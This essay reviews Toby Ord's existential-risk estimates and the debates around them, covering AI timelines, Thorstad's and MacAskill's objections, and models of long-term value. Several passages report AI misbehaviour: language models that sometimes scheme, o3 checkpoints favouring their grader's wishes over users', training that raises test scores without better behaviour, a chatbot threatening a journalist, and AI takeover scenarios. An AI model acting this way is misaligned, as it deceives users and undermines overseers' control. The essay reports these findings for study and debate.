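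Others object that numbers give these estimates too much authority. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when an alignment scientist says 10%, most people hear an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise thinks Hubinger's percentage made his claim sound scientific. Ord's table has the same problem, because readers may anchor on 1 in 6, and people who repeat it tend to leave out his warning that the figures are rough.

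Some people who take the danger seriously share part of this worry. Ajeya Cotra strongly disagrees with the sceptics about AI itself, but has more sympathy than most of her allies for their view that existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), she compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can agree on a verdict. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a consensus.

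Ord replies that words such as "serious" are worse than numbers. Tetlock's work supports him, since Tetlock originally complained that experts were too vague to be held to account. The critic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 2,000 also doubted that anyone knew enough to make sensible estimates, but gave numbers anyway to show the size of the disagreement with Ord. Without the numbers, the two might have seemed to differ only in tone.

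Ord also thinks the exact figure often matters less than people suppose. He wrote in *The Precipice* that the risk from AI would still be a key global priority if a reader put it at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he pointed out that a 1% chance of extinction means roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, has a similar view. Henry reports that Christiano declined to give a number in a public lecture, saying that whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 90%, it was plausible enough to prepare for.

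This works for deciding whether to act at all but, as Henry partly concedes, not for deciding how much to spend or which danger comes first. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. The critic's estimate for AI, 1 in 2,000, is half Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

### What Ord had changed his mind about by 2024

In his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reconsidered four of the risks from his book. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered and the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had been narrowed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now put it between 2.5 and 4 degrees, with a 95% chance that it was below 5.

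Nuclear risk had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord thought it most likely that stockpiles would start to grow again. Larger stockpiles would matter for his estimate of a 2% chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's potential, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew how existing arsenals could cause extinction. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn its support.

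Some changes lowered the risk from pandemics and others raised it. Companies developed several covid vaccines within a year, although experts had expected at least a couple of years. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new disease before anyone knew to test for it. But scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them, and language models were making it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer one.

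He thought AI had changed in a way that undercut his book. In 2020 the leading systems were game-playing agents, trained by reinforcement learning to beat an opponent, and they had no knowledge of human values. Language models aren't inherently agents, so the takeover story Ord had told didn't directly apply to them. They were also trained on an enormous amount of text in which people judge one another's behaviour. Ord said the difficulty was now "making them care" about what people value, rather than teaching them what that is. He hoped that laboratories could use safe language models to help control more dangerous systems, or that governments could ban advanced AI agents without losing the benefits of other AI.

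Ord also thought language models might plateau near the human level, since they learn from human writing. But the race had become more dangerous, because the laboratories needed so much computing power that they depended on large companies, which wanted products quickly. Microsoft released a search chatbot that threatened a journalist, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and focusing on putting models into products. Governments had started to act, however. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States founded safety institutes.

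Ord called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new numbers, because his original estimates were heavily rounded and none had changed much. Later developments have undercut the hopeful part of that picture. In a November 2025 interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described how reinforcement learning had since made language models seek goals and sometimes scheme. The critic's doubt about motive is therefore weaker than it was when the leading models only predicted text.

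### Will AI surpass humanity this century?

Ord's first factor was a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be created this century. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly in software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the same month in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35% to 65% chance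 that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Ord expects a longer wait. In the interview he gave Wiblin in July 2026, he said that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. There might be one or ten more layers of ability to master after today's benchmarks. The recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and reinforce what worked. An AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run a great many that failed. He also thought AI research needs people who can choose the right questions and invent new concepts, which AI had not yet shown it could do. METR's November report partly answers these doubts, since it found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

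Forecasts of the year AGI will arrive have swung back and forth. Wiblin recorded a video on why experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but he admits in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026) that opinion had shifted again by the time he published it. These swings matter much less to an estimate that covers a century. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to a hundred or more. If he leaves 10% beyond the far end, he now gives such AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving within a century. He apparently has not published a new estimate of existential risk, but it is hard to see how his first factor could still be 50%.

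If the first factor rises from 50% to 95% and the second stays at 20%, the risk from AI becomes 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Assuming the risks are independent and the rest of Ord's table stays the same, the total risk is then about 26%, up from just under 18% by the same method. With the first factor at 95%, the risk from AI would stay at 10% only if the second fell to about 10.5%.

### Would humanity keep control?

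There is no good reason to expect the second factor to stay at 20%. The 20% is an average over every way that AI might surpass us this century, and whatever makes that more likely may also change how it happens. If it happens sooner, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control AI.

The risk from AI depends heavily on how far AI speeds up its own development. The older fear was that a program would rewrite itself repeatedly and surpass people within days, so its makers would have to get its values right before starting it. Ord told Wiblin that the gradual process now under way looks somewhat safer, because people can watch, correct mistakes and study the systems as they improve. He considers runaway self-improvement unlikely but credible. Even a temporary burst could let AI's abilities advance faster than safety research, or give the first company to achieve it an overwhelming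 lead. A model with bad goals could also pass them on to the successors it helps to build.

A burst might also come without the smaller accidents from which societies usually learn. This matters for Ord's total, which he cut from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 partly because he expected near misses to alarm people into acting.

Research on whether developers can make models care about what people want gives evidence in both directions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This shows training moving a model away from what people want and towards whatever earns the reward, which is close to Ord's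 original concern, though it isn't a desire for power.

In more encouraging work at Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that after a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test raised its score there but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. So good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but a good test score may not show that it has. The 20% is mostly about systems whose conduct people can't judge, unlike the older models in this study.

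The two factors also depend on what people do. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would end only if society decided there was a compelling case for developing it. If the moratorium held, it would lower the chance that AI surpasses us this century and give researchers longer to prepare. If it failed when several rivals were just below the limit, the race that followed could leave humanity with worse odds than before.

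## Humanity's long-term potential and the importance of this century

The greater humanity's potential, the more a 1 in 6 chance of losing it matters. Ord thinks that potential is enormous. He considers how long humanity could last, how far it could spread and how good life could become.

Ord told Andy Fitch of the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that humanity has about a million years left, or 10,000 centuries, if it lasts as long as a typical species. Some species have survived for hundreds of millions of years. In about a billion years the brightening sun will kill life on Earth unless humans, the only species that could intervene, do so. Our galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and there are billions of other galaxies. On quality of life, Ord pointed out that anaesthetics and painkillers have already removed much suffering, and that the best moments of people's lives are so far above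 the ordinary ones that ordinary life could become much better.

Wiblin found some of this oddly conservative. In one passage of the book, people move the dying Earth's plants and animals to another planet, preserving roughly what exists today. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had chosen such examples as lower bounds, things humanity could do without much more technology than it has now. Stranger visions repel many readers, who then assume the whole argument depends on them. He wanted to show that people can think the future worth protecting without accepting an alien one.

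The lower bounds make it plausible that a very good future is possible, but the value of avoiding a catastrophe depends just as much on how likely survivors are to build one, which the bounds don't measure.

### Security first, then reflection

Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. The first is to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, in which people work out what future to aim for. In the third, they bring that future about. He puts security first because only people alive during the dangerous period can get humanity through it, whereas later generations can work out the ideal future.

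Security would require new institutions as well as defences against particular dangers. Most people affected by today's decisions can't vote because they haven't been born, so Ord suggested to Fitch that legislatures such as the US Senate or the House of Lords might reserve seats for representatives of future generations. The reflection could then last for centuries. People would have to decide how to govern many planets, how far to alter their own bodies and minds, whether to pursue one shared future or many, and how to stop separate civilisations from fighting.

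Koehler wondered whether this would just be politics, since the largest public conversation people have now is political and tribal. Ord accepted that current political debate falls far short of what he has in mind, which is a consensus that people would still endorse in a thousand years. If moral disagreements can't be resolved, he would settle for the best available compromise. He took some hope from how philosophers and writers already discuss ideal futures without much fighting. But that is probably because nobody can yet act on the answers, and Ord expects that people may fight over them fiercely once they can.

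### What it is worth to remove one century's risk

Ord discussed a simple model with the hosts in which every century has the same value and the same existential risk, *r*, and people can reduce the risk only in their own century. Humanity then lasts about 1/*r* centuries on average. Removing this century's risk has a probability *r* of preventing a catastrophe, which would save a future of 1/*r* centuries. The expected gain is therefore *r* × 1/*r*, or exactly one century, whatever the risk is.

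If people could instead halve the risk in every century, they would double the expected length of the future, and the gain would be larger when the risk is low:

| Risk in every century | Expected future | Gain from removing this century's risk | Gain from halving the risk in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 centuries | 1 century | 2 centuries |
| 1 in 6 | 6 centuries | 1 century | 6 centuries |
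| 1% | 100 centuries | 1 century | 100 centuries |

Wiblin found this satisfying, but Koehler was suspicious of it. Ord used it to answer people who dismiss existential risk because it is small, since a small risk also means a longer future to protect. Koehler suggested that a high risk might be easier to halve, because some obvious mistake could be causing it. Ord guessed that halving is about equally hard at most levels of risk, except when catastrophe is nearly certain.

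He admitted that the model makes existential risk important but not overwhelmingly so. It becomes overwhelmingly important only if the risk falls over time. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, which is Ord's figure for natural risk alone. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 10,000 more, so removing this century's risk gains 1/6 × 10,000, or about 1,700 centuries. If this century's risk were only 1%, removing it would gain about 100. A higher risk now therefore makes removing it more valuable, provided the danger is temporary.

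### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad turned this proviso into an objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. If risk is 20% in every century, humanity will probably die out fairly soon whatever anyone does now, so there is little future to save.

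Ord tries several changes to the model that ought to help his opponents. In one, each century is more valuable than the one before, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century if it is 20%. Another change cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, which gains only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

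What can rescue the astronomical value is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, under different versions of the hypothesis:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
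|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries gained | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value falls quickly because surviving this century is of little use if humanity dies in one of the next twenty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a lot on staying alive. The other is in danger all year, will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

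### Is the danger temporary?

Ord thinks the present period of high risk can last only a handful of centuries. At a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. This is a good reason to expect the period to end, though possibly in catastrophe.

Ord's reasons for expecting a better outcome are mostly moral and political. Like Sagan, he thinks the danger comes from humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. He thinks the moral case for protecting the future is strong and that people have hardly heard it yet. Environmentalism and animal welfare became part of ordinary morality within a generation, and he recalled that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the environmental movement's start.

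Koehler found these examples worrying. More people care about factory farming and climate change than before, yet both problems have grown because of strong incentives. Ord replied that Britain had almost stopped burning coal and had steadily raised its standards for farm animals. But he conceded that his examples only partly support his view, since they show that moral concern can spread quickly but not that it overcomes such incentives. The weak response to covid that he later described also fits Koehler's view better than his.

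Thorstad complains that Ord says little about how humanity would become wiser or how that would reduce the risk by so much. If all countries acted as one, for instance, they would take into account how safety benefits everyone. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to their governments. Thorstad thinks this is far too little to reduce the risk as much as Ord expects. But his calculation measures how much more governments would care, and nobody knows how far the risk would fall if they cared twenty times as much. He is right that Ord has not explained how the risk would fall by so much.

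Other proposed mechanisms have problems too. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled how richer societies might spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but it treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the largest risks Ord identifies come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, which they haven't done so far. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth.

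Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. Ord's AI estimate also concerns a single transition, which humanity may have to survive only once. Even then, the other risks in his table come to about 1 in 11. If they stayed at that level every century, humanity would last only about 11 centuries on average after this one, and removing this century's 1 in 6 risk would add less than two centuries. For humanity to last much longer, the other risks would also have to fall, with or without AI's help.

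However, nobody has to be confident that they will. Wiblin imagined three equally likely worlds, in which risk rises, stays level or falls. Almost all the expected value is in the third, because that is where the long future is. Ord compared this to the economist Martin Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates, where the lowest rate comes to dominate over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply to related work of Thorstad's. If someone gives a 10% chance to risk falling to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and a 90% chance to it staying at 1 in 6, removing this century's risk still gains

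0.1 × 1,667 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 168 centuries.

Thorstad has shown that the case for astronomical value depends on an optimistic premise that its supporters often leave unstated. His doubts about that premise would have to be much stronger to make it negligible.

### The hinge of history

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped Ord start the effective altruism movement, doubts more generally whether this century is special. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he calls one time more influential than another if someone who wanted to improve the very long-run future would rather give extra resources to a like-minded person living at the first time than at the second, given that the recipient must use them immediately instead of investing them. The "hinge of history" hypothesis is that now is the most influential time of all.

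MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is 10 billion centuries. That gives at least a million centuries in expectation, so he put the prior that this century is the most influential at about 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that span raises it to 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it isn't. MacAskill thinks informal arguments about future technology can't be that strong, especially since people at the birth of Christianity, in the Reformation or during the world wars might also have thought they were living at the most influential time. His final estimate of the probability was between 0.1% and 1%.

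He also argued that someone in 1600 who cared about the distant future would have done better to pass resources on to us, because they knew nothing of AI or expected value. People in the future will presumably know far more than we do, so perhaps we should do the same. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later paper on the subject notes that $1 growing at 5% a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years. But savings can't reduce the risk of a catastrophe that happens before anyone spends them.

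Ord mainly disagrees with the prior, which he thinks should fall over time because some events that would make a century the most important can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct or locks in its values in one century, no later century can decide its future. Suppose the chance of such an event is the same in every century but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After *n* centuries without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next century. For our species, which has existed for about 2,000 centuries, that is about 1 in 2,000.

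In his comments on MacAskill's post, Ord argued that counting people makes more sense than counting centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to roughly 1 in 20. Someone who gave only 10% credence to Ord's model and 90% to MacAskill's would still arrive at about 1 in 200.

MacAskill replied that Ord had changed the subject from whether this is the most influential time to whether a decisive event will happen soon. He also argued that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under the rule, the first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the beginning of our species, civilisation or industry. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later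 ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He objected that MacAskill's own prior makes extinction this century almost impossible merely because we expect a long future, an expectation that already assumes extinction is unlikely.

Ord thought the best objection to his prior was that, applied naively, it implies the key century has almost certainly already happened, with a probability of something like 99.999%. Koehler didn't mind this, since early human populations were so small that history could easily have gone another way. It bothered Ord because he believes that extinction and a near-ideal future are both still possible. He suggested multiplying his prior, which falls over time, by humanity's power to affect the future, which began low and has grown. The result would peak somewhere in the middle, though he had no idea exactly when. He worried that this was rigging a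 model whose virtue had been its simplicity.

That worry is fair, and it leaves little reason to trust the 1 in 20 figure. His more modest claim, that nobody can rule out a decisive century just by counting how many centuries there might be, is much stronger. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous. The estimates in *The Precipice* don't require this to be the most important century. If the risk is now 1 in 6 and could fall, reducing it is extremely valuable even if some later century matters more.

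MacAskill also disagreed with Ord about the risk itself. In early 2020, he discussed a new, lower estimate of extinction risk in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Wiblin later told Ord that MacAskill had by then put this century's existential risk at under 1%. One of MacAskill's reasons was that almost nobody wants everyone to die, so people would work hard to prevent it. Ord agreed that this helps, but he expects governments to do much too little. Britain, with about 1% of the world's people, would get only about 1% of the benefit to those now alive, and most of the other benefits would go to future generations. Governments have argued for decades over who should cut carbon emissions first, and the arguments about AI are harder to follow.

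### Surviving without flourishing

In the interview, Wiblin said it seemed more likely than not that humanity would survive and then do something "incredibly lame" with its future. Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential rather than an existential catastrophe. If people spend millions of years on a poor path that they could leave at any time, there is no moment at which they lose their potential. If an oppressive regime became impossible to remove, the lock-in itself would be an existential catastrophe. Ord prefers to limit his definition to fairly sudden events, which researchers can study in similar ways, and to leave the choice of a good future to the long reflection.

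MacAskill (2025) thinks this problem deserves about as much priority as survival. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, he supposes, as an illustration close to his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but that its future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain.

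Ord's estimates give a much smaller ratio. He puts survival this century at 5 in 6, close to MacAskill's 80%, but he gives humanity a 1 in 2 chance of eventually achieving something close to its best future, which implies a 60% chance if it survives the century. If we count every other future as worthless, making survival certain would add 10% of the best future's value, and making a surviving humanity certain to succeed would add 33%, about three times as much. The two philosophers differ here mainly in how likely they think survivors are to find a good future and choose it.

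MacAskill is pessimistic because he thinks only a narrow range of possible futures are among the best. A world like ours without its obvious flaws might still be worth only a small fraction of what people could achieve, and they might never notice what they were missing. He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, rather than any particular ideal. Viatopia is a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, with low existential risk, many moral views and careful collective decisions. Ord's long reflection is one form this might take.

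MacAskill is less willing than Ord to leave the matter to later generations. Decisions about who controls advanced AI, which values it has, what rights digital beings get and who owns resources in space could shape the future for a very long time, and people may make them before humanity reaches existential security. He admits that it isn't clear how much anyone can do about this now, and considers that the strongest argument against his view.
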